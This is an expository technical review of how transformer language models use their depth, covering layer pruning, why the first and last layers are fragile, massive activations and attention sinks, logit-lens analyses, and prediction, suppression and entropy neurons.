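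$$g_\ell = 1 - \min\Big(1, \sum_{m \leq \ell} s_m\Big)$$

The gate multiplies the layer's contribution to the stream. Once the total reaches 1, the token skips every layer from that one to the layer at the mirrored position in the upper half. Tokens that start skipping at earlier layers therefore miss more layers, and the middle layers process the fewest tokens. Later tokens also can't attend to a skipped token in the layers that token skipped.

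After training on about 10 billion tokens, models that skipped layers had no better loss than ordinary models with fewer layers and the same estimated computation. With no penalty for using layers, the gates stayed almost fully open and the model performed like an ordinary 12-layer one. Open gates alone are weak evidence against redundancy, because without a penalty, training will keep a layer that helps even slightly. The comparison with shallower models is stronger evidence, because if easy tokens didn't need the middle layers, skipping those layers for easy tokens should have beaten removing layers for every token.

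However, the design may have made skipping layers unusually harmful. A study by He and colleagues found that a trained model can tolerate prompt tokens skipping the upper layers, but only if later tokens can still attend to those tokens in the upper layers. Lawson and Aitchison's design prevented this. A 12-layer model also has far fewer layers to spare than the 32- to 80-layer models in the pruning studies, so the result may not apply to them.

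### Which abilities suffer first

Pruned models tend to lose the ability to write out solutions long before they lose the ability to choose among given answers. With ten layers removed, Llama 2 13B kept nearly all of its MMLU score but fell from 28.9% to 2.4% on GSM8K.

Gromov and colleagues saw the same split in Llama 2 70B. Scores on GSM8K and HellaSwag began to fall as soon as they removed any layers, while MMLU scores stayed flat. They suggest that deeper layers matter more for reasoning than for stored knowledge.

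Deleting even one layer can also hurt a model's ability to predict exact words. When Garcia deleted only layer 17 from Qwen3-8B, the model kept about 96% of its scores on HellaSwag and ARC-Easy, which are multiple-choice, but only 75% of its score on LAMBADA, where it has to produce the exact word. The multiple-choice figures are slightly inflated because guessing alone would earn part of those scores, but that can't account for most of the difference.

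One possible explanation is that errors accumulate as a pruned model generates text. Men and colleagues let the prompt tokens skip the ten layers but sent every generated token through every layer. The GSM8K score recovered to 26.9%, close to the original 28.9%. The model could evidently read the problem without those layers but needed them to write the solution.

Gromov and colleagues argue that accumulated errors don't explain why accuracy on some tasks falls as soon as pruning begins. They had the pruned model write out its reasoning before answering MMLU questions, and accuracy still stayed flat over a long stretch of pruning. This is a weak test, because writing out the reasoning lowered even the original model's accuracy, from about 69% to 43%. If the written steps weren't helping, errors in them may not have mattered much. HellaSwag supports their argument better, because it needs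 no long written answer and accuracy on it still declined from the start.

Some of the collapse may come from the pruned model failing to give a usable answer. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, Llama 2 7B's accuracy fell from 51.5% to 30.3% after pruning. Random guessing between "yes" and "no" would score about 50%, so the pruned model probably often gave neither answer.

The recovery on GSM8K doesn't settle whether the deeper layers do the reasoning or mainly prevent small errors in the text, because sending the generated tokens through every layer restores both functions. One could test this by giving a pruned model a correct partial solution and having it choose the next step from a list. If it still failed, accumulated errors and badly formatted answers couldn't be the reason.

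## Why the first layers are so sensitive

Pruning methods can often remove many middle layers, but deleting the first layer, or swapping it with the second, wrecks the predictions of every model that Lad and colleagues tested. This sensitivity can end abruptly. In Garcia's tests, GPT-2 Medium kept only 62.5% of its average accuracy on six benchmarks after losing its first layer (layer 0), but 96.6% after losing layer 5. Deleting layer 3 raised perplexity by 5.3%, about as much as deleting a middle layer.

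This abrupt change counts against two general explanations. One is that the residual stream still has a small norm in the early layers, so each update changes its direction more. The other is that an early error passes through more layers before reaching the output. Both effects are probably real, but they should fade gradually with depth. Layer 3 of GPT-2 Medium has 20 layers above it and layer 0 has 23, which is hardly enough to explain the difference in sensitivity. The small norm could explain more, because the first update may have a larger norm than the embedding. But it can't easily explain why deleting layer 6 of Qwen3-8B raises perplexity by 73.9%, while deleting layer 1 raises it by only 23.0%. Some early layers must perform specific computations that later layers depend on.

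### Converting the embeddings

Lad and colleagues suggest that the first layer is an extension of the embedding. It converts each token's raw vector into the form that all later layers received in training. Without it, those layers receive vectors unlike the ones they were trained on.

They also write that the first layer is "only a function of the current token". This can't be true of the whole layer, because its attention sublayer reads the embeddings of earlier tokens. It is true of the first MLP in Pythia, where the two sublayers run in parallel and the MLP reads only the embedding at its own position. In GPT-2, the MLP runs after attention, so its output depends on earlier tokens too.

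A test shows that this context matters in practice. It cuts a long text down to its last few tokens and compares the final token's state with its state in the full text, after subtracting the average state. On texts from the Pile, keeping five tokens gives a much closer match than keeping one, even immediately after layer 0, so layer 0 depends on more than the current token.

The read substitutions in LLaMA-7B complicate the conversion account, though it could still be mostly right. Perplexity rose from about 6 to 868 when layer 1 read the raw embeddings, but only to 8.8 when layer 7 did. If every later layer needed the converted form, one might expect more damage at layer 7. But layer 7's update is only one of 32, and losing it entirely may raise perplexity to roughly 8.8 anyway. Deleting layer 0, by contrast, changes the input to every layer above it at once.

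### Joining pieces of words

The early layers also perform detokenization, which joins the pieces of rarer words, such as "refurbishments", and joins words that belong together, such as a first name and a surname.

Lad and colleagues looked for attention heads that do this, known as subjoiner heads. They used 16-token sequences, half of which ended in a four-token word. One head in layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B attended from the word's last token most strongly to its first token, and less to the tokens in between. This pattern was absent when the last four tokens didn't form a word. More generally, attention in the early layers is mostly on nearby tokens, and it becomes less local in later layers.

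The test with shortened texts partly supports this. With five tokens of context, the states match the full-text states best in the earliest layers. The match worsens gradually until about layer 10, then levels off. With ten tokens, punctuation matches less well after layer 0, while word pieces match especially well, as one would expect if the model joins them before doing much else.

But this specialisation is weak. Even ten tokens of context rarely give a near-perfect match, so the early layers also use more distant tokens. The match declines over the same layers with five tokens of context as with ten. If the model processed the nearest tokens first and slightly more distant ones later, the ten-token match should last into later layers.

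Detokenization probably can't explain the collapse when the first layer is missing. The subjoiner head is in layer 2, and common words are single tokens that need no joining. A model that lost only the ability to join word pieces should do badly mainly on split words and names, but deleting the first layer makes predictions uncertain in general. Scoring whole words and word pieces separately would help check this.

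Joining tokens better explains why several early layers matter as a group. The pruning method SLEB rated layers 2 and 3 of GPT-2 Medium as individually the least important, but deleting both raised perplexity by 63.2%. That is an increase of 0.49 in loss per token, compared with 0.05 for deleting layer 3 alone. Perhaps either layer can do most of a job that the model can't do when both are missing. In Llama-3.1-8B, deleting layers 2 to 6 raised perplexity from 8.3 to 71.8, while deleting the next five layers, 7 to 11, raised it only to 15.4. These results are consistent with joining tokens, but also with any other work that several early layers share.

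### Massive activations

Early layers also produce a few enormous numbers that the rest of the model depends on. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports at most four of them among about 40,000 numbers in a middle-layer state of LLaMA2-7B. The largest was about 2,600, while the median size of all the numbers was 0.2. These massive activations always appear in the same two dimensions of the stream, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They arise within a single layer near the bottom of the model and stay almost constant until near the top.

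Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, trace how this happens. The first token of a text can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear operation to it whatever comes next. This pushes nearly every possible first token towards one particular direction, $s$. When they put each token in Qwen3-8B's vocabulary at the start of a text, 99.93% of them produced massive activations. An early MLP then amplifies whatever points along $s$. If $x$ is its normalised input, the affected dimension $k$ of its output is roughly

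$$\text{MLP}(x)_k \approx \lambda_k (s \cdot x)^2$$

where $\lambda_k$ is very large. Because of the square, an input twice as far along $s$ gives four times the output. (The formula treats one of the MLP's non-linear steps as if it did nothing. Later work found that this is roughly true of Llama 2 7B but not of five other models.)

Normalisation then turns the result into nearly the same vector for every text. In LLaMA2-7B, before any learned scaling, it reduces a value of 2,600 to about 55 and a typical value of 0.2 at that position to about 0.004. Later layers therefore receive almost nothing from that position except the massive activations. Many attention heads put most of their weight on this position, which researchers call an attention sink. A head's weights have to add up to 1, and the sink seems to be a harmless place to put weight that isn't useful elsewhere. This would explain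 why some models did so badly when they could no longer attend to the marker at the start of a text.

Sun, Chen and colleagues tested how much the models depend on massive activations by setting them either to zero or to their average over 100 texts at the point where they first appear. The accuracy in the table is the mean over five tests.

| Massive activations | LLaMA2-7B perplexity | LLaMA2-7B accuracy | LLaMA2-13B perplexity | LLaMA2-13B accuracy |
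|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to average | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Setting the massive activations to zero makes the model collapse, but setting an equal number of ordinary values to zero did no harm. Replacing the massive activations with their averages works as well as keeping the real values, so they act as constants and carry practically no information about the text.

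A handful of unusually large weights in the MLP's last matrix produce these values. Researchers call such weights super weights because a model depends so heavily on so few of them. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) reports that training only such weights, from 100 to 8,192 at a time with everything else frozen, fails to teach the model something new.

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, argue that a single number in the MLP's input switches the massive activations on. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, this number averages 8.8 at the first token, while the other tokens in their example had values between −0.8 and 1.0. On ten sentences, they overwrote it at the first token and measured the average share of attention that token received in the next layer. At −7.5 or below, the massive activations disappeared and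 the share fell from 0.89 to about 0.46. (Some of what remains is unavoidable. In a ten-token sentence, perfectly even attention would still give the first token a share of 0.29.)

But the share stayed at 0.89 for every value down to −2.5, so giving the first token the value of an ordinary token doesn't remove the sink. Changing this number can clearly switch the sink off, but other parts of the token's state must also help to trigger it.

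### Layer 6 of Qwen3-8B

If massive activations make early layers sensitive, deleting the layer that creates them should harm the model unusually badly. The table shows where these activations begin, as reported by Mao and colleagues and by Sun, Canziani and colleagues, with layers counted from 0.

| Model | Layers in the model | Layer where massive activations begin |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 16 | 1 |
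| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 3 and 4 |
| QwQ-32B | 64 | 4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 6 |

In Qwen3-8B, the massive activations begin in layer 6, the layer that stood out in Garcia's deletions. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (Wong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also places the start of this model's main attention sink at layer 6. This would explain why layer 6 is in two of the three neighbouring pairs with no finite KL in Garcia's replacement tests. A copy of layer 5 or 7 in its place probably wouldn't create the massive activations.

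So far, the evidence shows only that the massive activations appear at the same layer whose deletion does the damage. Deleting layer 6 also removes everything else the layer does. The damage is also much milder than in the LLaMA2 models, with perplexity rising from 12 to 21. Qwen3-8B may depend less on massive activations, or a later layer may create them when layer 6 is missing. Deleting the layer and adding the activations' average values back by hand would help show whether their loss causes the damage, but nobody seems to have published that test.

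This account could also be tested on other models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the main sink appears at layer 1, so deleting that layer should do far more damage than deleting layer 2 or 3. Garcia reports deletions of layers 2 and 3 but not of layer 1. In LLaMA-7B, layers could take the state after layer 2 as input with almost no loss, but nearly all of those tested did clearly worse with the state before layer 2. A massive activation created in layer 2 would produce this pattern. Massive activations begin one layer earlier in Llama 2 7B, however, so someone would have to check where they begin in LLaMA-7B.

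Massive activations can't directly explain why deleting the first layer is catastrophic, because none of the models in the table creates them in layer 0. Deleting layer 0 could still prevent them indirectly, by changing the input to the MLP that creates them. In Llama 2 7B, that MLP is in layer 1, and without layer 0 the first token may never line up with the direction that triggers it. But massive activations can't account for all the sensitivity in the early layers, since deleting layers 2 to 6 of Llama-3.1-8B leaves layer 1 in place and still raises perplexity more than eightfold.

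A model trained without massive activations can predict text equally well. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained several versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens. The standard version had a perplexity of 10.1 and a maximum activation of 3,818. Adding a second normalisation at the output of each sublayer gave a perplexity of 9.8 and a maximum activation of 520. Replacing normalisation with a function that limits each number separately gave 10.0 and 153. Both modified versions still had attention sinks. Deleting the early layers of these models one by one would test whether massive activations cause much of the sensitivity. If they do, the versions without them should have no early layer as sensitive as layer 6 of Qwen3-8B.

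Newer designs, too, may have more than one layer of this kind. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) studies Qwen3.6-27B, in which only 16 of the 64 layers use full attention. On 256-token texts, an attention sink was present for 11 of 50 prompts at layer 15 and for none at layer 19. A sink was present again for 11 prompts at layer 47 and gone by layer 51.

Wong and colleagues found additional attention sinks that start in the middle layers of several Qwen models and last 2 to 22 layers. In the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model they examined most closely, the MLP in layer 22 creates some of these sinks by giving certain uninformative tokens very large states. The additional sinks receive less attention than the main one, so it's unclear whether deleting the layers that create them would do unusual damage.

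### Missing work or unfamiliar input

After the first layer is deleted, the residual stream still contains every token's embedding, and attention in the remaining layers can still read them. No layer adds information about the text, since each one computes its update from the embeddings and earlier updates. Lad and colleagues' claim that the deletion leaves the rest of the network blind to the immediate context is therefore too strong. They make a separate claim that it throws the network "off distribution", meaning that the later layers receive inputs unlike any in training.

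Deleting a layer removes the processing it does, such as joining two word pieces. Later layers may need that processing less than the damage suggests, and may simply respond badly to a state they never received in training. If so, a large loss would be poor evidence about what the deleted layer does.

One of Garcia's results strongly suggests that this happens. Removing layers 1 and 2 from Qwen3-8B increases its loss per token, but removing layer 3 as well eliminates more than half of that increase. So that part of the damage must have come from layer 3's response to the unfamiliar state and the effects of that response in later layers.

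The experiments on massive activations support the same conclusion. Setting four numbers to zero destroys LLaMA2-7B's performance, even though those numbers carry almost no information about the text. Deleting a layer that produces them would therefore make the layer seem far more important for processing the text than it is. Replacing the layer's update with its average would preserve such constants. Lad and colleagues considered this but removed updates entirely so that their deletions would be comparable with their swaps.

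For the first layer, a more informative version would use a separate average for each token in the vocabulary. If $t_i$ is the token at position $i$, and $\bar{f}_0(t)$ is layer 0's average update over many occurrences of token $t$, then

$$h_1[i] = h_0[i] + \bar{f}_0(t_i)$$

One possible test replaces the first layer with a lookup table of its average output for each token. If the model still worked almost normally, the first layer's main role would be to convert embeddings. If the model failed mainly on names and words split into several tokens, combining tokens would matter more. The first position would need its own averages because attention treats the first token differently. Averages over all positions might prevent massive activations from forming, and the model could then collapse for a reason unrelated to context.

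Nobody seems to have published this test on ordinary text. The closest result is from Mamidanna and colleagues, who studied addition. They replaced each token's state after the first 15 layers of Llama-3-8B with an average for that token and position, and the model still added correctly. This favours conversion over joining, but none of the numbers in those sums were split across tokens, so the model had no numbers to join.

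Retraining after a deletion is harder to interpret. With 200 steps of light fine-tuning, Garcia reversed 48–60% of the damage from pruning Qwen3-8B. A quick recovery after deleting the first layer would suggest that the later layers only had to adapt to a new kind of input, but fine-tuning could also have taught layer 1 to do layer 0's work. To rule this out, one could freeze the rest of the model and train only a linear map in place of layer 0, applied to each position separately. The map could convert the embeddings to a different form but couldn't combine tokens, so any recovery would come from the conversion alone.

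## Why the last layers are sensitive too

Researchers can often prune many of the layers in the upper half of a model with little harm, yet disturbing the last layer does more harm than disturbing most others. These findings are largely compatible because they mostly concern different layers. Even the simplest pruning rule that Gromov and colleagues tried spares the last layer. Removing half of the 80-layer Llama 2 70B this way would delete layers 39 to 78 and keep layer 79.

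### Where the end begins

In LLaMA-7B, the late middle ends just below the last layer. Above layer 3, only the last layer did clear damage when it read the hidden state from one layer earlier than usual. The boundary falls at slightly different depths in other measurements.

| Models | What changes near the top | Where |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | A slightly old input starts to do harm | Last layer of 32 |
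| Llama 2 13B | States stop resembling those in the middle | Last one or two layers of 40 |
| Pythia, several sizes | States stop resembling those in the middle | Last layer |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Updates grow again relative to the stream | Last few layers of 80 |
| 16 models from five families | Neurons that promote particular tokens become rarer | About the last 10% of layers |

The growing updates probably explain part of the damage, since deleting a layer with a larger update leaves a larger error. Csordás and colleagues found the same rise in Llama 3.1 8B and 405B. Lad and colleagues report that MLP outputs are largest in the final layers of all 16 models they studied, but they measured absolute length. Because the residual stream grows too, the length of an update relative to the stream is better evidence.

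Not all models make small updates in the late-middle layers and large ones in the last layers. In Qwen3 14B, the relative size of the updates falls much less in the upper half than it does in the Llama models. In Qwen3 32B, the late layers contribute more than the early ones.

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that massive activations appear again at the first token in the last two layers, but does not identify the cause. Activations created in the last layer can't explain damage at other positions, because no later layer uses the first token's state.

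### When the prediction settles

The logit lens reads a mid-stack state as if it were the final one. The blogger nostalgebraist described it in *interpreting GPT* (2020). With $W_U$ for the output matrix and softmax for the step that turns scores into probabilities, it is

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{Norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

The logit lens, applied to the input of layer $\ell$, gives exactly the prediction the model would make without layer $\ell$ and all the layers above it. Applying the lens just below the last layer therefore shows the effect of deleting that layer. A full logit-lens curve shows the effect of removing more and more layers from the top.

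For Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues plotted two such curves. One gives the KL divergence between the lens prediction and the final one, and the other gives the overlap between their five most likely tokens. Near the middle of the stack, the KL starts to fall and the overlap starts to rise sharply. This is also where the updates shrink and the layers stop mattering much for later positions. The second half of the stack therefore seems to spend most of its work on refining the current prediction. (The overlap ignores order, so the same five tokens in reverse would count as a perfect match.)

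Tokens vary widely around these averages. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) traced predictions through four models, including Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which both have 32 layers. Final predictions that were determiners, such as "the", first reached the top rank at around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives took until nearly layer 20. When Pythia-6.9B gave factual answers of three tokens, the first token emerged at around layer 27, the second at around layer 20 and the third at around layer 12. Removing late layers should therefore do the most harm to predictions of content words and the beginnings of answers.

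Some predictions settle only at the end of the network. Nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a text that repeats the phrase "when people say plasma" and cut the text off before the second "plasma". The model predicted the word correctly, but "plasma" became the top-ranked prediction only in the last few layers.

### Conversion and the lack of repair

The final layers may be sensitive because they convert the residual stream into a form that the output matrix can decode. If so, the stream would already contain the correct prediction before these layers, but the output matrix could not yet decode it.

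Gupta and colleagues used a version of the logit lens that allows for this, called the tuned lens. It applies a trained linear map $A_\ell$ and an offset $b_\ell$ before reading the state:

$$\text{tuned}(h_\ell) = \text{lens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The map can rotate, stretch and shift a state, but it can't bring in information from other positions. If the last layer only converted the format, such a map could replace it with almost no loss.

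The last layer seems to do more than form the output, at least in Pythia-6.9B. On a test that asks whether a text is positive or negative, the tuned lens favoured "positive" on average up to the last layer, so the final choice between the two answers apparently depends on that layer. *From Noise to Diversity* (2026) leaves the last two layers out of its analysis because they supposedly form the output rather than take part in reasoning. The sentiment result suggests that this common assumption is too simple.

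The last layer also has no later layers to compensate for its errors, whereas self-repair can reduce the damage from deleting an earlier layer. This may explain only a small part of the difference in sensitivity, and the size and content of the missing update probably matter more. In Llama 3.1 70B, layers in the second half respond weakly when another layer in that half is missing, so they can't be repairing much of the damage. The lack of later layers also means that nothing can amplify the last layer's error.

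Conversion might also explain why the simple pruning rule works well only with healing. After the rule deletes a large block, the last layer receives a state from dozens of layers earlier, and it may need healing to adapt to this input.

### Prediction and suppression neurons

A neuron, one of the inner values of an MLP, has an output vector $w$, which the MLP adds to the stream in proportion to the neuron's value. The product $W_U w$ gives the neuron's direct effect on the score of each token in the vocabulary. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) classified neurons by how these effects are distributed across tokens, and Lad and colleagues used the same method.

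If $x_v$ is the effect on token $v$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over the vocabulary, the two statistics are

$$\text{skew} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{x_v - \mu}{\sigma}\right)^3\right], \qquad \text{kurtosis} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{x_v - \mu}{\sigma}\right)^4\right]$$

High kurtosis means the neuron affects a few tokens far more than the rest. With positive skew, the neuron raises those tokens' scores and counts as a prediction neuron; with negative skew, it lowers them and counts as a suppression neuron.

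Suppose a neuron raises 100 of 50,000 tokens by the same amount and leaves the others alone. Its skew is about 22 and its kurtosis about 498, compared with 0 and 3 for a bell curve. A neuron that lowers those 100 tokens has the same kurtosis and a skew of −22. In GPT-2 Medium, one prediction neuron promotes years between 1700 and 2050, and one suppression neuron lowers tokens that contain an opening parenthesis.

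Across the 16 models, prediction neurons begin to appear around the middle of the stack and are most common at about 85% of its depth, or around layer 27 in a 32-layer model. The KL from the logit lens falls fastest as these neurons become common. After the peak, prediction neurons become rarer, while suppression neurons increase sharply and outnumber them in the last few layers. Gurnee and colleagues had found the same late shift in five GPT-2 Medium models trained from different random starting points, and largely the same pattern in five Pythia models.

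The placement of prediction and suppression neurons may be another reason why the late middle layers tolerate damage better than the last ones. Prediction neurons are spread over many layers, and groups of them promote the same tokens, so deleting one layer removes only part of the support for a prediction. Suppression neurons are concentrated in a few layers, so fewer remain to compensate when one of those layers is deleted. This is only an inference from where the neurons are, and testing it would require removing them.

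The classification uses only the weights, so it doesn't show how often a neuron is active. Its labels are also more reliable for GPT-2, Pythia and Phi than for Llama and Qwen models, where a neuron's value is the product of two terms and can be strongly negative. When it is, a "suppression" neuron raises the scores of its tokens.

Looped models run a block of middle layers several times and then a final block once. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) finds that prediction and suppression neurons tend to be in the final block. Ouro is an exception. Its repeated block contains these neurons, and the first layers of each later pass have to convert the state back from its output form. A state that is ready for the output matrix therefore seems hard to process further, which would explain why most models wait until the end to prepare the state for output.

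### What suppression does

Lad and colleagues propose that suppression neurons sharpen the prediction by removing leftover features and lowering the probability of unlikely tokens. To test this, they took five neighbouring layers and ran each one twice in a row before moving to the next. Repeating layers in the second half of the stack consistently made the predictions more confident.

That result doesn't show that the layers remove noise. Running a layer twice adds roughly the same update twice. If the update favours the leading token, doubling it widens that token's lead and makes the prediction more confident, even if the layer removes no noise.

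The neurons' behaviour on real text also fits the proposal poorly. Gurnee and colleagues found that suppression neurons are active far more often when the next token belongs to the group they suppress. They suggest that these neurons respond when a group is plausible but not certain, and keep the model from assigning it too much probability.

An experiment by Lad and colleagues on GPT-2 XL also supports this. They trained simple classifiers to predict from a single neuron's value whether the next token would end in "-ing". The best classifiers used suppression neurons and did about as well as the model's own predictions. A neuron that lowers the probability of "-ing" tokens can therefore still be a good predictor of them.

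Late suppression can make an answer wrong. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) finds that when a model is asked how many times a letter occurs in a word, the correct count is often present inside the model but loses probability in the last layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, the MLP in the second-to-last layer removes about 4% of the probability mass from the correct answer on average. The last layer's attention removes another 9%, and its MLP removes 8%. In the LLaMA model, the last MLP accounts for almost all of the suppression, about 7.5%. Deleting the last layer might improve some of these answers, though language models are unusually weak at counting letters.

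The source of late suppression isn't always clear. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tests a similar conjecture, that MLPs in layers 28 to 35 suppress the correct answer in a task about time preferences. No single MLP had a large enough effect when patched alone. The final normalisation or the interaction with the output matrix might be responsible instead.

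### The right token with the wrong confidence

A state can favour the right token and still give poor probabilities, because multiplying all the scores by the same positive number can change how confident the prediction is without changing their order. For example, if a model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, doubling the scores changes these to about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02.

| Scores | Probabilities | Same top token? | KL from original |
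|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | Yes | 0 |
| Halved | 0.52, 0.28, 0.20 | Yes | 0.07 |
| Doubled | 0.91, 0.07, 0.02 | Yes | 0.19 |

Top-1 agreement is perfect in every row. If damage to the last layer mainly changes the scale of the scores, it will show up in KL and perplexity but not in accuracy.

Some neurons in the last layer, called entropy neurons, do almost nothing except change this scale. They write to directions of the residual stream that the output matrix maps almost to zero. In GPT-2 Small, these directions make up about a dozen of the 768 dimensions. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied entropy neurons in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*.

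Entropy neurons work through the final normalisation. Let $u$ be the part of the final state that the output matrix reads and $n$ the part that it ignores, at right angles to $u$. Then

$$\text{scores} \propto \frac{W_U\, u}{\sqrt{\lVert u \rVert^2 + \lVert n \rVert^2}}$$

A longer $n$ shrinks all the scores by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same. If $n$ grows from zero to the length of $u$, every score falls to 71% of its former value.

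To check this account, Stolfo and colleagues fixed individual neurons in GPT-2 Small at their average value and measured the effect on the loss. When the researchers also kept the normalisation from responding to this change, the effect was much smaller for six entropy neurons but not significantly different for 100 randomly chosen neurons.

When a text repeats itself, GPT-2 Small becomes very confident about the next token, and one entropy neuron limits that confidence. Holding the neuron at its usual level during the repetition cut the entropy of the output by up to 70%. The uncertainty the neuron adds slightly raises the loss when the prediction is right, but prevents a large loss when the model is confidently wrong.

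Some of this adjustment happens before the last layer. Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025) found in *Calibration Across Layers* that several open-weight models keep correcting their confidence in the upper layers after they have settled on an answer to an MMLU question. Changing the residual stream along a small set of directions made confidence match accuracy more closely without making the answers worse. Damage to the late middle layers could therefore also affect confidence more than accuracy.

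Poor calibration can't fully explain the damage at the top. When Lad and colleagues disturbed the last layer, scores on HellaSwag, ARC-Easy and LAMBADA generally collapsed too. A change of scale alone would leave the top token on LAMBADA unchanged. Losing the entropy neurons should also make a model overconfident, but swapping the last two layers of the fragile models made their predictions very uncertain. These neurons still run in a swap, so they could be responding too strongly to an unfamiliar input, but the lower scores mean that the ranking of the tokens must have changed as well.

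### GPT-2 as an exception

GPT-2 models may largely keep their predictions after a last-layer swap because of their depth or dropout, but their output matrix could also be a reason. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to score them, while Pythia uses separate matrices. Sharing the matrix may keep the residual stream closer to its output form throughout, so the last layer would have less to convert. This would fit nostalgebraist's finding that the plain logit lens gives sensible guesses from the middle of GPT-2.

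The 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3.2 each use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, as GPT-2 does, so swapping their last two layers would help test whether this sharing protects GPT-2. If their predictions collapsed as Pythia's do, that explanation would be very unlikely.

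## Shallow paths, gradual refinement or ordered steps

The first and last layers seem to have distinct functions, which leaves open how the layers between them work together. They could act as short, nearly independent computations, or each could slightly improve the same prediction. The stack could also work in stages, or in steps where some layers need the results of others. These accounts overlap, but they imply different results when layers receive old input or run in the wrong order.

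### An ensemble of shallow paths

The ensemble account comes from image recognition. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, studied networks in which each module adds its output to a running total, as a transformer layer does. Information can go through or around each module, so a network of $n$ modules contains $2^n$ paths from input to output.

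The two-layer toy model, which multiplies the stream by 1.1 and then by 1.2, has four paths:

$$10 \times 1.1 \times 1.2 = 10 + 1 + 2 + 0.2$$

The 10 bypasses both layers, the 1 passes only through layer 1, the 2 only through layer 2, and the 0.2 through both. Deleting layer 1 removes the 1 and the 0.2, while giving layer 2 an outdated input removes only the 0.2. So if long paths contribute little, layers can use outdated inputs with little change to the output.

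In a network with 54 modules, more than 95% of paths pass through 19 to 35 modules. But Veit and colleagues found that nearly all of the gradient (the training signal) arrives along paths of 5 to 17 modules, which make up 0.45% of all paths. Small updates are enough to produce this pattern. If each of 32 layers multiplies the stream by 1.1, the average path passes through 16 layers, but the average length weighted by contribution is about 3.

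Deleting any one module from the 54-module network had no noticeable effect on its accuracy on small images, except that deleting a module that reduces the image's resolution had a somewhat larger effect. When Veit and colleagues deleted several modules or swapped random pairs, the error rose smoothly with the amount of change, as one would expect from an ensemble, a group of models that vote on the answer. They describe the drop in performance after ten deletions as slight, but the error had risen from about 6% to about 20%. Performance dropped severely after 20 deletions.

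*Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) provides perhaps the best support for this account. It trained a network only 14 layers deep, with ten modules side by side at each step. The network's error was 6.42%, against 6.37% and 6.61% for two 110-layer networks with the same number of parameters. Classifying small images evidently needs far fewer than 110 ordered steps, though cutting the number to 8 raised the error to 7.37%.

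Path counting explains less about language models. Every layer lies on exactly half of the paths, so the count alone predicts the same damage whichever layer is deleted. But deleting the first layer is catastrophic, and layer 6 of Qwen3-8B matters much more than layer 7.

With non-linear layers, the output also isn't a sum of separate contributions from each path, as it is in the toy model, because $f_2(h + f_1(h))$ generally differs from $f_2(h) + f_2(f_1(h))$. The split into paths is exact for gradients and for very small errors, because multiplying out $(I + J_2)(I + J_1)$ gives one term per path. It therefore describes how small disturbances spread better than it describes what the network computes. A path that enters layer 20 straight from the embeddings also isn't a small working model, since layer 20 never received raw embeddings in training.

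### Refining one prediction

On the iterative account, each layer nudges the state towards a better prediction of the next token. In its purest form, the update would be a step downhill on the loss:

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell - \eta\, \nabla \mathcal{L}(h_\ell)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}(h_\ell)$ is the loss the model would have if it predicted directly from $h_\ell$, and $\eta$ is the step size. A step computed from a slightly earlier state still points in roughly the right direction, so read substitutions and swaps should do little harm. Skipping a layer removes one step, and later layers can partly compensate because they start from a worse prediction. Lad and colleagues cite self-repair and overlapping computations as support for this view.

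But the layers can't all perform the same kind of step, since copies of one middle layer were such poor substitutes for the others in Llama 2. The lower half of the stack also doesn't seem to work on the prediction directly. Lad and colleagues trained a linear classifier at each layer to tell whether a word such as "bank" had the same meaning in two sentences. Accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked near the middle and then fell. At the peak, predictions read through the logit lens were still very uncertain, so the model had encoded the word's meaning, apparently before it had narrowed down the next token.

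Gradual refinement fits the upper half better, as the logit-lens results of Csordás and colleagues suggest.

### Four stages

Lad and colleagues propose that the stack works in four stages, in an attempt to combine gradual refinement with specialised components.

| Stage | What the layers do | Signs of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detokenization | Combine nearby tokens into words and names | Deletions and swaps are catastrophic; attention does much of the work |
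| 2. Feature engineering | Build up features of each token from its context | Classifiers find more information in the states, but the prediction hardly improves |
| 3. Prediction ensembling | Turn these features into plausible next tokens, using many components together | Prediction neurons appear; the prediction becomes more certain |
| 4. Residual sharpening | Remove obsolete features that add noise | Suppression neurons appear; certainty and the size of MLP outputs increase |

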